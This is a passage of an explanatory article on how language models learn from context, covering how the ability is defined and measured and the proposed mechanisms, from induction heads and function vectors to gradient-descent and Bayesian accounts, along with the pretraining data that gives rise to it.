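# Context learning in language models: what it is and how it is trained and measured

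## What does it mean for a language model to learn from context?

Context learning is a language model's ability to pick up a task, a rule or new knowledge from the text it receives and act on it, without any change to the model. For example, someone can paste the manual for a new coffee machine into a chatbot, ask why the red light blinks, and get a correct answer even though the machine did not exist when developers trained the model. The term covers both learning from worked examples, usually called in-context learning, and learning from documents that contain knowledge the model lacks.

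### Weights and context

Language models read and write tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a sequence of tokens, a model computes a probability for every token that could come next. To produce an answer, the software around the model picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again, repeating these steps until the answer is complete.

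A language model's output probabilities depend partly on its weights, which are numbers set during training. OpenAI's GPT-3 has 175 billion weights, according to *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020). The probabilities also depend on the context, which is everything in the model's input when it answers, including instructions, examples, documents and earlier turns of a conversation.

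Most of the information in a model's weights comes from pretraining, the first and largest stage of training. The model predicts the next token across a large body of text, and after each batch the training program adjusts the weights slightly to make the actual next token more probable. For GPT-3, this text was 300 billion tokens long, according to the textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021). Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller, chosen dataset, often thousands of labelled examples of a single task. After that, the weights normally stay fixed while people use the model.

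The context window is the maximum amount of context a model can take in at once. GPT-3's was 2,048 tokens, or a few pages of text, while *Learning to Learn from Context* (AllSpark Team, 2026) puts today's windows at up to millions of tokens. What a model learns from context is temporary. *When Thoughts Become Memory* (2026) describes how a frozen model processes the context afresh each time it runs, whereas fine-tuning stores what is learned in the weights. If the user starts a new conversation without the coffee machine's manual, the model can no longer use what it learned from it.

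### When a context has taught something

Suppose a prompt defines a parcel as a "dorn" if it is fragile and weighs more than five kilograms, and as a "plim" otherwise. The model must then classify a seven-kilogram box of wine glasses. The right answer is "dorn". Nothing in the weights connects that word with parcels, so the model has to take the rule from the prompt and apply it to a case the rule does not mention.

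In symbols, write $\theta$ for the weights, $C$ for the context apart from the question, $x$ for the question and $y$ for the answer. The model draws its answer from

$$p_\theta(y \mid C, x),$$

and context learning means that a change in $C$ alone, with $\theta$ fixed, makes the answers better. Dong, Li and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey on In-context Learning*, give a version for tasks with a list of candidate answers. There $C$ holds a number of worked examples and perhaps an instruction, and the model's prediction is the candidate with the highest score.

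The formula does not separate learning from knowing already. A model that says Paris is the capital of France will say so with an encyclopedia article in the prompt or without one. So the definition needs a comparison: a context has taught the model something if the model answers new questions better with it than without it. "New" matters here, because a model that finds the exact question and its answer in the prompt only has to copy. One way to put a number on the improvement is

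$$G(C) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\log_2 p_\theta(y \mid C, x) - \log_2 p_\theta(y \mid x)\right],$$

where the average runs over new questions $x$ and their correct answers $y$. This is the gain in bits, and *When Thoughts Become Memory* uses the same currency, bits saved on held-out questions, to value both contexts and changes to the weights. If a model splits its bets evenly between "dorn" and "plim" without the rule, and gives the correct label a probability of 0.95 with it, the rule is worth about 0.93 bits per question. A misleading context has a negative value.

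Some theorists define learning from context by a fixed limit on error. Under a definition that *TabPFN* (2025) recounts, a model has learned a class of functions in context if, after seeing examples of one function from the class, its expected error on a new input stays below a set tolerance. This works in experiments where the researcher draws the function at random, since no stored answer fits every function, but it works badly for manuals and technical standards, which the model may have read in pretraining. Without the text in its prompt, one model that the AllSpark Team tested answered every question about a famous technical standard correctly, but its score fell to nearly zero when the team rewrote the standard with changes to details such as names and numbers.

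*Ignorance or Incompetence?* (2026) collects public benchmark results that compare models with and without a document in the prompt. On 114 telecom tasks, adding a manual of procedures raised the success rate of GPT-4.1 from 34.2% to 51.8% and that of OpenAI's o4-mini from 42.1% to 59.4%. These gains don't establish whether the models lacked the information in the manual, since a manual can also help a model use what it learned in training. With the manual, GPT-4.1 also solved 53% of the tasks it had never solved without it. This is better evidence that the model lacked the information, but the benchmark allowed only four attempts per task, and the model might have solved some of these tasks without the manual on a fifth.

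### How the idea entered the field

Before 2020, researchers usually adapted a language model to each new task by fine-tuning it on thousands to hundreds of thousands of labelled examples. OpenAI's GPT-2 could attempt tasks specified only in the prompt, but it did poorly, scoring 4% on Natural Questions, a set of factual questions. Brown and colleagues suspected that this ability would improve with scale. They trained GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times the size of GPT-2, and tested it on over two dozen datasets without updating its weights.

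"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" tested GPT-3 with three kinds of prompt. A zero-shot prompt contains only an instruction in plain language, such as a request to translate English into French. A one-shot prompt adds one worked example, and a few-shot prompt adds as many as fit in the context window, typically 10 to 100. On TriviaQA, a quiz that GPT-3 had to answer without looking anything up, it scored 64.3% zero-shot, 68.0% one-shot and 71.2% few-shot. The few-shot score matched or beat those of the best fine-tuned models under the same restriction. This result made people take prompting seriously. On some tasks, however, such as judging whether one sentence implies another, GPT-3 did little better than chance even with examples.

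The TriviaQA examples were other quiz questions with their answers, and knowing who wrote one novel does not tell anyone who wrote another. The facts behind the extra seven points must therefore have already been in the weights. The examples presumably made the task and the expected form of an answer clearer.

Another test in the same paper is closer to the parcel example. The researchers gave GPT-3 definitions of invented words, which were certainly new to it, and had it use each word in a sentence. When told that a "yalubalu" is a vegetable resembling a big pumpkin, it wrote about trying one that had grown in a garden. For "screeg", defined as swinging a sword at something, it wrote "We screeghed at each other for several minutes", which is awkward and oddly spelled but uses the meaning. Brown and colleagues used the term "in-context learning" for both kinds of case, and left open how far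 GPT-3 was learning tasks rather than recognising them.

Developers now train models to follow instructions, so zero-shot prompts have become the usual way to use them. Long context windows can now hold far more than a hundred examples.

### Three uses of one term

Researchers have since used "in-context learning" or "context learning" for at least three measurable things, and a finding about one may not hold for the others.

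The broadest use concerns prediction in general. A model's loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to that token, so a low loss means a good prediction. Loss tends to fall along a text. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) found that, for a model of fixed size, it falls roughly as a power law in the token's position, within a context of 1,024 tokens. Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, turned this into an in-context learning score:

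$$S = L_{500} - L_{50},$$

where $L_t$ is the average loss on the $t$-th token over many texts. They wanted a general yardstick for their study of induction heads, components of the model that continue repeated patterns. A more negative score means that the model gets more out of the intervening text. In nearly all their models it settled near −0.4 nats (units of the natural logarithm), so the correct token at position 500 received, on a geometric average, about one and a half times the probability of the correct token at position 50.

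The score is attractive because it doesn't require choosing a task, but it combines the effects of everything in the context that helps prediction, such as the topic, the author's style and a recurring surname. Part of the score also reflects the language itself rather than the model. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) points out that uncertainty about the next token cannot rise, on average, as more of the preceding text becomes available, so even a perfect predictor would usually show a falling loss.

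Brown and colleagues popularised a narrower use of the term, in which learning from context means that performance on a particular task rises as the prompt gains examples. The two measures correlate on average, but they differ in how they change with model size. Olsson and colleagues found about the same score in small and large models, while Brown and colleagues found that larger models often gained more from examples. The constant score may be partly an artefact, because a large model already predicts the 50th token well, and taking a further 0.4 nats off a low loss is probably harder than taking it off a high one. Either way, a flat score is not evidence that a model has stopped getting better at learning tasks.

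The newest use of "context learning" comes from Dou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) at Tencent and Fudan University, who reserve the term for when a model gains new knowledge from a document or body of data and reasons with it. In one of their examples, the context sets out the legal system of an invented country, with statutes and precedents, and the model must decide a dispute under it. CLBench-V, a later benchmark, extends the idea to contexts that include figures, tables and maps.

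### Is learning from documents a separate ability?

Dou and colleagues distinguish their sense of learning from context from in-context learning by where the knowledge comes from. A handful of English–French pairs in a prompt shows the model what the user wants, but the model already learned French in pretraining. In the invented legal system example, the knowledge comes from the context, and the model contributes only its general ability to reason. To check that the knowledge was missing from the weights, Dou and colleagues gave a model the questions from CL-bench, their collection of such tasks, without the contexts, and it solved fewer than 1%. They describe traditional in-context learning as mostly picking up formats and shallow heuristics, and the TriviaQA result fits that description well.

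Some researchers define in-context learning more broadly. In *The broader spectrum of in-context learning*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2024) argue that prompting with examples is one part of a continuum. They say some kind of in-context learning occurs wherever the best possible predictor with access to earlier text beats the best possible one without it. The continuum runs from repeating a recently seen item, to working out what "it" refers to in a sentence about a trophy too big for a suitcase, to learning a labelling scheme from examples, to adapting to a complicated new situation. *Nested Learning* (2025) also adopts the most general definition, the ability of a model to adapt to and learn from a given context, and objects that later formal work narrowed the idea.

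The objection is right that the boundary is not sharp. GPT-3's prompt for invented words contained both examples of the task and a definition that the model could not have known. Examples can also carry new knowledge. If a researcher arbitrarily labels dogs as 1 and cats as 2, the model can learn that scheme only from the examples. In one of Dou and colleagues' own categories, models must infer laws from experimental data, which looks a lot like learning a function from input-output pairs.

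But a difference of degree can still be large. Lampinen and colleagues concede that their definition may seem to make the term meaningless, and they stress that skill at one point on the spectrum does not guarantee skill at another. A model may infer a format from three examples and still misapply a rule on page forty of a handbook. So it seems best to treat learning from examples and learning from documents as overlapping parts of the spectrum, and to ask how much of the answer the context had to supply in each test. Comparing answers with and without the context gives at least a rough measure of this for both kinds of learning.

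### Retrieval comes before learning

Retrieval selects the text that goes into the context, and context learning is the model's use of that text. *Can Jev Improve Demonstration Retrieval for In-Context Learning?* (2026) describes this division for worked examples. A retrieval method scores every example in a collection for relevance to the question $x_q$, often by similarity of wording or meaning, and puts the top $K$ into the context $C_q$. The model, with its weights fixed, then chooses the answer $y$ that maximises $p_\theta(y \mid C_q, x_q)$. The same division applies when a search tool fetches pages from a company's files.

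A wrong answer can come from the search or from the model's use of the text, and the remedies differ. If the search missed the relevant page, a better model may not help. Dou and colleagues criticise earlier benchmarks for mixing the two, and they put everything a task requires in the context to rule out search failures. In *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification*, Zhong, Li and colleagues (2026) tried twelve methods of retrieval, reflection and verification on those tasks and found limited gains over giving the model the full context. This suggests that the difficulty lies mostly in using the text. The result is weaker evidence about retrieval in general, because these contexts average about 10,000 tokens and fit easily into a modern context window, while a company's archive may not.

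## What does the model compute when it learns from examples?

A language model uses the examples in its context to produce an answer without changing its weights. Some researchers explain this by tracing the components that carry information from the examples to the answer. Others compare the model's answers with those of known learning procedures, such as gradient descent and Bayesian inference. These explanations conflict less than they seem to because they describe different things. Most of the direct evidence comes from models far smaller than today's best.

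Nearly all large language models are transformers. A transformer represents each token as a long list of numbers, its hidden state, and passes these states through a stack of layers. Most layers contain attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). The attention heads copy information from earlier tokens into the current one, and the MLP is a small network that transforms each token's state separately. Both add their output to the hidden state. After the last layer, the final token's state determines the probabilities for the next token.

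An attention head decides what to copy by matching. From the hidden states it computes a query vector $q_i$ for the current token, and a key $k_j$ and a value $v_j$ for each token up to that point. Leaving out some scaling, its output at position $i$ is

$$\sum_{j \le i} a_{ij} v_j, \qquad a_{ij} = \frac{\exp(q_i \cdot k_j)}{\sum_{m \le i} \exp(q_i \cdot k_m)}.$$

The better the query matches a token's key, the more of that token's value the head copies. The exponentials and the division, together called the softmax, make the shares $a_{ij}$ add up to one.

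### Induction heads

Suppose a novel mentions "Mrs Dursley" and later reaches the word "Mrs" again. A model can predict "Dursley" with two attention heads in different layers, as Olsson and colleagues explain (the steps below treat each word as one token):

1. A previous-token head copies information about each token into the token after it, so the hidden state of "Dursley" now records that "Mrs" came before it.
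2. In a later layer, the induction head turns the current token, "Mrs", into a query and compares it with keys that describe each token's predecessor. The best match is "Dursley".
3. The induction head copies from "Dursley" and so raises the probability that "Dursley" comes next.

Induction heads apply a general rule rather than recalling common phrases. They complete the pattern A, B, …, A with B whatever A and B are, and Olsson and colleagues identify them by testing them on repeated sequences of random tokens. The rule can also make predictions worse, as when the novel first mentions "Mrs Potter". A model with induction heads does worse there than one without them, because "Dursley" followed "Mrs" both times before.

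Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training. In models with more than one layer, most of the ability to use context appeared abruptly, between about 2.5 and 5 billion tokens into training. They measured this ability by how much the loss dropped between the 50th and 500th tokens. The drop was under 0.15 nats before this window, then rose to a level it kept for the rest of training. Induction heads formed in the same window. One-layer models showed neither the abrupt improvement nor induction heads. This fits the mechanism, since an induction head needs an earlier layer to prepare its keys.

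Two changes that coincide may have a common cause, so the researchers also intervened. They altered the architecture so that a head could blend each token's key with the key of the token before it, which makes a separate previous-token head unnecessary. One-layer models then acquired the ability, and deeper models acquired it sooner. In another test, they switched off heads in trained models (ablation). In small models with attention layers but no MLPs, switching off the induction heads removed almost all of the benefit from context.

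The evidence is much weaker for large models. Olsson and colleagues had no ablations for their full-scale models, which went up to about 13 billion weights, so for these they relied mainly on correlations and individual examples. In one example, a head met the strict definition of an induction head but also matched abstract patterns. The prompt contained lines such as "March fish: 0" and "blue cherry: 3", where the number depended on whether the line paired a month or a colour with an animal or a fruit. At the colon, the head put about 65% of its attention on earlier lines of the right category. So an induction head can match by meaning as well as by exact wording, but a few such heads don't show that the mechanism accounts for most learning from examples.

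Later ablations give similar results. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) tested models on artificial token sequences. Without their induction heads, models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights fell to chance, while a model with 3 billion did badly but still beat chance. Switching off an equal number of other heads did little harm. Even in small models, though, copying from context doesn't depend on attention heads alone. In *Reading Without a Reader* (2026), which covers eight small open models, switching off the MLP in the same layer as the strongest induction head hurt copying at least about as much as switching off the head itself. In the smallest model, the damage on the study's scale was 2.16 for the MLP and 1.41 for the head.

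### Vectors that stand for a task

Copying from the prompt can't explain every correct answer. After the examples "hot → cold" and "tall → short", a model often completes "early →" with "late", which isn't in the prompt. The hidden states must somehow represent the task of giving the opposite.

Hendel, Geva and Globerson (2023), in *In-Context Learning Creates Task Vectors*, found a way to isolate such a representation. One of their prompts pairs fruits with colours: "Apple → Red, Lime → Green". The procedure has two runs:

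1. After the examples, the researchers add a dummy query, "Plum →", and record the hidden state of the last arrow at a middle layer. This is the task vector.
2. They then give the model only "Corn →", with no examples, and overwrite the arrow's hidden state at the same layer with the recorded vector. The model answers "Yellow".

The dummy query keeps the answer out of the vector. If the researchers had recorded the state after "Corn →", they might have carried just the answer, "Yellow", from one run to the other. Across 18 tasks and seven models, the procedure kept about 80–90% of the accuracy the models reached with examples in the prompt, compared with 10–20% with neither examples nor vector.

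This leaves open whether the model relies on such a vector when it can also look back at the examples. To test this, Hendel and colleagues showed the model examples of one task and inserted the vector for another. When the examples showed picking the last item in a list and the vector was for picking the first, the model followed the vector 78% of the time. When the examples showed changing verbs from the present to the past tense and the vector came from examples ending in "-ing", it followed the vector 95% of the time.

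Todd, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Function Vectors in Large Language Models*, traced where the information comes from. They ran models on many prompts for a task and averaged each attention head's output at the final token. Next they shuffled the answers in the prompts, so that the examples no longer showed the task, and put back one head's average at a time to see how far the probability of the correct answer recovered. A few heads had much larger effects than the rest. In GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion weights, the researchers kept the top 10 of 448 heads and added up their averages:

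$$v_t = \sum_{a \in \mathcal{A}} \bar{a}^{\,t},$$

where $\mathcal{A}$ is the set of chosen heads and $\bar{a}^{\,t}$ is a head's average output on task $t$. They called $v_t$ a function vector and added it to the hidden state about a third of the way through the network.

On six tasks, including antonyms, capitals and English–French translation, the vector raised GPT-J's average accuracy on prompts without examples from 5.5% to 57.5%, and that of Llama 2 with 70 billion weights from 8.2% to 83.8%. Todd and colleagues counted only questions that the model already answered correctly with ten examples, so these figures measure how much of an existing ability the vector recovers. The antonym vector also worked in ordinary sentences. When GPT-J completed "When I think of the word [word], it usually means", it gave the word's opposite 0.3% of the time without the vector and 67.7% with it.

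A function vector seems to activate an ability the model already has rather than contain the ability itself. The same vector produces the capitals of countries that were not in the examples, so those capitals must come from the weights. The vectors are therefore good evidence that examples can select a task, but weaker evidence about how a model learns an entirely new one. The tasks were also simple, and Hendel and colleagues studied only single-token answers. They did not establish how the model forms the vector. *Understanding Task Vectors in In-Context Learning* (2025) conjectures that it is a linear combination, or weighted sum, of the examples in the prompt.

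### Which heads matter more?

Induction heads and the heads that carry function vectors both attend to the answers in the examples, so the effects of one are easily mistaken for those of the other. In *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, Yin and Steinhardt (2025) compared the two kinds in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion weights. They scored every head on both mechanisms, then removed the top scorers by replacing each head's output with its average across tasks to erase its information about the particular prompt.

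At first both kinds of head appeared to matter, though function-vector heads mattered more. The researchers then removed induction heads but kept the 2% of heads with the highest function-vector scores. In models with more than a billion weights, this lowered few-shot accuracy only slightly more than removing heads at random. Removing function-vector heads but keeping the top induction heads still lowered accuracy substantially. The gap between the two effects grew with model size, and in the smallest model the two kinds of head mattered about equally.

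This result can explain why earlier ablations seemed to show the opposite. *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models* (2026) cites Crosbie and Shutova as evidence that induction heads matter, because accuracy on a range of tasks fell when they removed the top-scoring ones. Some of those heads probably carried function vectors too. The choice of measure matters even more. When Yin and Steinhardt used Olsson and colleagues' loss-based score instead, induction heads mattered more than function-vector heads in models above 345 million weights, although the difference shrank as models grew. The two studies can therefore both be right about what they measured.

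*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* (2026) found a similar split in other architectures. It compares an ordinary transformer with one that gains layers during training and one that runs the same layers repeatedly. In all three, removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did. For predicting later tokens, induction heads became more important than function-vector heads in the two modified designs, which also relied on induction heads more than the ordinary transformer did.

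Training records suggest a link between induction heads and function-vector heads. In the Pythia family of open models, Yin and Steinhardt saw induction heads emerge around step 1,000 of 143,000 and function-vector heads around step 16,000. Many function-vector heads had high induction scores earlier in training, which then declined. No function-vector head became an induction head. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction helps the more complex function-vector mechanism develop, but they did not test this by blocking induction heads during training. Few-shot accuracy also begins to rise when induction heads appear, well before function-vector heads do, so induction may contribute to few-shot learning early in training.

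If two heads do similar work, removing them one at a time can make both look unimportant. Ablation also requires access to a model's internals, and published tests of this kind on frontier models are rare. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on the inner workings of models, still describes the induction circuit as clear in a two-layer model and more complex in larger ones.

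### Gradient descent inside attention

Studies of attention heads show where information flows, but not what procedure turns a set of examples into a prediction. Numerical tasks help identify that procedure because researchers can compare a model's outputs with those of textbook methods. The best-known proposal is that the model runs gradient descent on a tiny model held in its hidden states. Gradient descent, the method behind ordinary training, changes a model's weights step by step in the direction that reduces its error fastest.

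Take the simplest possible task, in which each answer is the input multiplied by an unknown number $w$. For examples $(x_i, y_i)$, measure the error by

$$L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i (w x_i - y_i)^2.$$

One step of gradient descent from a starting weight $w_0$, with step size $\eta$, gives

$$w_1 = w_0 - \eta \sum_i (w_0 x_i - y_i)\,x_i.$$

The prediction for a new input $x_q$ is then

$$w_1 x_q = w_0 x_q + \sum_i \underbrace{\eta\,(y_i - w_0 x_i)}_{\text{value}}\;\underbrace{(x_i\, x_q)}_{\text{key} \times \text{query}}.$$

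A linear attention head, which is an ordinary attention head without the softmax, computes the sum on the right if its query is the new input, its keys are the example inputs and its values are the scaled errors.

Let the examples be (1, 2) and (2, 4), the query 3, the starting weight 0 and the step size 0.2. The gradient at zero is −(2 × 1 + 4 × 2) = −10, so the weight moves from 0 to 2, and the prediction is 2 × 3 = 6. Linear attention gives the same prediction without explicitly computing the weight. The values are 0.2 × 2 = 0.4 and 0.2 × 4 = 0.8, the products of key and query are 1 × 3 = 3 and 2 × 3 = 6, and the output is 0.4 × 3 + 0.8 × 6 = 6.

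von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, proved this equivalence for inputs and outputs with many dimensions. (They average the error over the examples instead of adding it up, so the same step in their notation would be 0.4.) They then checked whether training finds this solution by itself. They trained a single layer of linear attention on a stream of random regression tasks, each with ten examples, and after a simple rescaling its weights matched the ones they had built by hand. Its predictions also matched those of gradient descent on inputs outside the training range, including where gradient descent does badly. *One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (2023) adds a theorem that explains the match: with one such layer, a single gradient step is the best available strategy.

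Models with several layers did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer, and matched a faster variant that also transforms the inputs at each step. Standard softmax attention fitted the theory less well. When inputs and answers came as separate tokens, as they do in a real prompt, a two-layer model learned to copy neighbouring tokens together in its first layer and take the gradient step in its second. The copying closely resembles what a previous-token head does, which connects the result to induction heads.

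These were small models trained only on regression problems. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) object that results from such models are weak evidence about language models, which learn from ordinary text. They point out that in a model the size of LLaMA-7B, von Oswald and colleagues' construction would need more than 99.99% of the entries in some weight matrices to be zero, but the real matrices have far fewer zeros. Another problem is that shuffling the examples in a prompt often changes a language model's answer, whereas gradient descent on the whole set adds up the examples' contributions, so their order makes no difference.

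Shen and colleagues also compared prompting with fine-tuning directly, by giving LLaMA-7B up to eight examples in its prompt and separately fine-tuning it on the same examples. The model's most likely tokens overlapped less between prompting and fine-tuning than between two prompts with the same examples in a different order. Fine-tuning on eight examples gave only 42% accuracy at sorting news stories by topic, and it took 512 examples to reach 69%.

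This is good evidence that putting examples in a prompt is not the same as fine-tuning on them. It is weaker evidence against the narrower idea that some attention heads compute something like a gradient step on a small internal model. Testing that idea requires knowing where the internal model is, and Shen and colleagues could try only a few plausible locations. They conclude that the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent is still an open hypothesis.

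### Context as a temporary change to the weights

A more recent result makes a broader claim about weight changes. According to Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, any context has exactly the same effect on a model's output as a certain change to its MLP weights. Let $A(x)$ be what the attention layer passes to the MLP when the model sees only the query, $A(C,x)$ what it passes on when the context is there too, and $W$ the MLP's first weight matrix. In a simplified block, the change

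$$\Delta W = \frac{W\,[A(C,x) - A(x)]\,A(x)^{\top}}{\lVert A(x)\rVert^{2}}$$

satisfies $(W + \Delta W)\,A(x) = W A(C,x)$. The rest of the network receives the same numbers either way, so the output is the same. The matrix $\Delta W$ has rank one, which means that it can be written as one column of numbers multiplied by one row. Dherin and colleagues prove that it is the smallest change that does the job, and they extend the result to stacks of realistic layers.

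The result is easy to check with single numbers. If attention outputs 3 without the context and 4.5 with it, and the MLP multiplies by a weight of 2, the MLP outputs 6 without the context and 9 with it. Raising the weight to 3 gives 9 without the context. For another query, attention might output 1 without the context and 2 with it, and the weight would have to rise to 4 to match. Because the equivalent weight change depends on the query, the context can't, in general, be replaced by a single fine-tuned model for all queries.

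The model never computes $\Delta W$, as Dherin and colleagues make clear. They also say that their description of the changes as steps of gradient descent is partly a matter of algebra, because any series of additions to a matrix can be rewritten that way. The equivalence holds for any prompt and any weights, even those of a random model that learns nothing useful from its context, so it can't by itself explain why language models learn well.

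Their experiments add some support for a closer link with learning. In small transformers trained on linear regression, the implied weight changes pointed in much the same direction as those from fine-tuning on the same examples, and reduced the error in a similar way. The researchers also fitted a single fixed weight change to many queries at once, and in a single-layer model this came close to reproducing the context's effect on new queries. It is unclear whether this would work for a long prompt in a large language model.

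### Learning as a guess about the task

The Bayesian account concerns what the model infers, and leaves the machinery open. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2021), in *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference*, propose that a model uses the examples to infer a hidden concept that they share, which it can do because documents in its pretraining data also tend to stick to one concept. In a simplified form, where examples are independent once the task is known, the probability of a task $\tau$ given examples $e_1, \dots, e_n$ is

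$$p(\tau \mid e_1,\dots,e_n) \propto p(\tau)\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(e_i \mid \tau).$$

The model then answers by averaging the predictions of all the tasks, weighted by these probabilities.

Imagine a prompt that labels film reviews as 0 or 1. One possible task is to label them by sentiment. It starts with a probability of 0.1, and it fits the examples perfectly, giving each observed label a probability of 1. Its only rival, with a starting probability of 0.9, is that the labels are coin flips, so each has a probability of 0.5. After $n$ examples, the probability of the sentiment task is

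$$\frac{0.1}{0.1 + 0.9 \times 0.5^{n}},$$

which is about 0.47 after three examples and 0.88 after six. Each example doubles the odds in favour of sentiment, from 1:9 at the start to 8:9 and then 64:9.

This helps to explain why a few examples can be enough, because the model only has to pick out one task from those to which it already assigns some probability. The number of examples needed grows slowly with the number of candidate tasks. *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023), a survey, describes a later theoretical bound in which the error falls as $\log(N)/\tau$, where $N$ is the number of components in a mixture and $\tau$ now stands for the length of the context. The account is limited to tasks with a starting probability above zero, because a probability of zero stays at zero however many examples support the task.

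Xie and colleagues tested their theory on a small synthetic dataset. Both transformers and LSTMs trained on it learned from examples. LSTMs are an older type of network that processes text one token at a time and has no attention heads in its standard form. So attention heads can carry out this kind of inference, but they aren't necessary for it.

### Telling the accounts apart

Several of these accounts can be true of the same model. Bayesian inference defines the answers the model should give, gradient descent is one way to reach or approximate them, and attention heads could carry it out. A function vector might then be the model's record of the task it has inferred. In linear regression, some of the overlap is exact. If the unknown weight has a bell-shaped (normal) prior around zero and the answers contain normal noise, the Bayesian estimate equals that of ridge regression, a standard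 method that pulls the estimate towards zero. Repeated small gradient steps on the examples lead to the ordinary least-squares answer.

But the procedures make different predictions, even in the small example above. The table shows what four of them predict for the query 3, first from the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), and then with (−1, −2) added. The Bayesian row assumes that the prior and the noise both have variance 1.

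| Procedure | Two examples | Three examples |
|---|---:|---:|
| Copy the answer of the nearest example | 4 | 4 |
| One gradient step of 0.2 from zero | 6 | 7.2 |
| Least squares | 6 | 6 |
| Bayesian estimate that expects noise | 5 | 5.14 |

The gradient step gave the exact answer for two examples only because 0.2 happened to be the ideal step size for those inputs. With a third example, a step of the same size overshoots, even though all three examples fit the same rule.

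Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, ran this kind of comparison on trained transformers. They proved that a transformer can carry out either a gradient step or an update of ridge regression. They also trained models on regression problems with eight-dimensional inputs and tested them where the examples did not determine the answer, so different methods would give different predictions. On data without noise, a 16-layer model's predictions were close to those of least squares, and much less close to those of one step of gradient descent or copying from nearby examples. The best-matching method depended on the model's depth and the noise in the data, and large models behaved like Bayesian estimators. The researchers could also decode the estimated weights from the later layers, which is some evidence that the model computes them on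 the way to its answer.

Language models do not seem to match exact versions of either the gradient-descent or the Bayesian account. The formula for the film reviews multiplies the examples' probabilities together, so their order should make no difference there either. Xie and colleagues did see order effects in their synthetic experiments, where the data were more complicated than independent examples. A sharper test uses the martingale property. Suppose that a Bayesian learner gives the label 1 a probability of 60% for some review. If it works out its new prediction after each possible next example, and weights each prediction by how likely it thinks that example is, the average must still be 60%. Otherwise it could predict which way its prediction would move, on average. *AutoElicit* (2024) reports that other researchers found language models violating this property on data whose order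 should not matter, and concluded that learning from context is not Bayesian. The violations rule out exact Bayesian inference in the cases they tested, but a model could fail the test and still weigh possible tasks in a roughly Bayesian way.

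## Why does pretraining produce this ability?

Pretraining adjusts a model to predict the next token, not explicitly to learn from examples. Before GPT-3, researchers who wanted a network to learn from a few examples trained it to do so by reassigning the labels in every training sequence, so that the network could succeed only by using the examples in that sequence. OpenAI did not train GPT-3 this way, but the model still developed the ability.

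Pretraining produces this ability partly because using the context lowers the loss. Suppose half the texts in a training set use British spelling and half American. The first time "colour" or "color" appears in a text, a model can do no better than give each spelling 50%. After that, a model that uses the earlier spelling will have a lower loss than one that doesn't. Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues (2025) argue in *Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* that whenever training text comes from a mixture of sources and each document comes from only one, good prediction requires adapting to the context, whatever the architecture.

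This explains why a model adapts to the kinds of text in its training data, but not how it handles a new task. A model could memorise every task in its training data and use the context only to identify which one applies. To find out when models can also do new tasks, researchers have trained small models on artificial data, where they can control what there is to memorise.

### Data that favour the context

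*Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (Chan, Santoro and colleagues, 2022) used Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, with 20 drawings of each. Each training sequence contained eight drawings, each followed by a number as its label, and then a ninth drawing whose label the model had to predict. Each character kept the same label throughout training, so the model could always predict the right label by memorising which one belonged to each character.

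In "bursty" sequences, the ninth drawing's character also appeared three times among the first eight, so the model could copy the label from there. A second character also appeared three times, so the model couldn't rely on giving the most common label. The remaining sequences used random characters, so their context rarely helped.

The researchers then tested the two strategies separately. To test learning from context, they showed the model four drawings each of two characters it had never seen, with the labels 0 and 1 assigned at random, and asked it to label another drawing of one of them. Guessing would be right half the time. To test memorising, they used familiar characters with their usual labels but left the character the model had to label out of the context.

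More bursty sequences in training made models better at learning from context and worse at memorising. Increasing the number of characters from 100 to 1,600, and then to 12,800 by rotating and flipping the drawings, had the same effect, because each character became rarer and the model had fewer chances to memorise it. Learning from context also improved when a character could have several labels, as long as its label stayed the same within a sequence. Natural text has all these features. The name of a minor figure in a novel may appear often in one chapter and nowhere else, and many words change their meaning from one text to another.

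In these experiments, models learned one strategy at the expense of the other, whereas large language models clearly have both. Chan and colleagues got both in one model by making some characters much more common than others. They gave the character of rank $x$ a probability

$$p(x) \propto \frac{1}{x^{\alpha}}.$$

With $\alpha = 0$, all characters are equally common, and the model learned only from context. With $\alpha = 1$, the tenth most common character appears a tenth as often as the first, and the model memorised the most common characters while still reading the labels of new ones from the context. With more skew, it lost the ability to learn from context. Word frequencies in natural languages also have an exponent of about 1, but Chan and colleagues caution that the best value may depend on the training set-up.

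The architecture mattered too. Recurrent networks, including LSTMs, never beat chance on the context test, even with the same data and number of weights. Xie and colleagues' LSTMs did learn from examples in synthetic text, so whether a network without attention can learn from context seems to depend on the task.

### How many tasks are enough?

Chan and colleagues tested their models on new characters, but the job was always to find a matching drawing and copy its label. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023), Raventós, Paul and colleagues asked whether a model pretrained on a limited number of tasks can learn different ones. In their experiments, a task is a list $w$ of eight numbers drawn from a normal distribution, and the answer for each input $x$ is $y = w \cdot x$ plus noise. They drew $M$ such tasks, pretrained transformers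 on only those tasks with up to 16 examples per prompt, and tested them on freshly drawn tasks.

They compared the transformers with two reference predictors. The first is the best possible if only the $M$ training tasks exist. It estimates $w$ as a weighted average of them,

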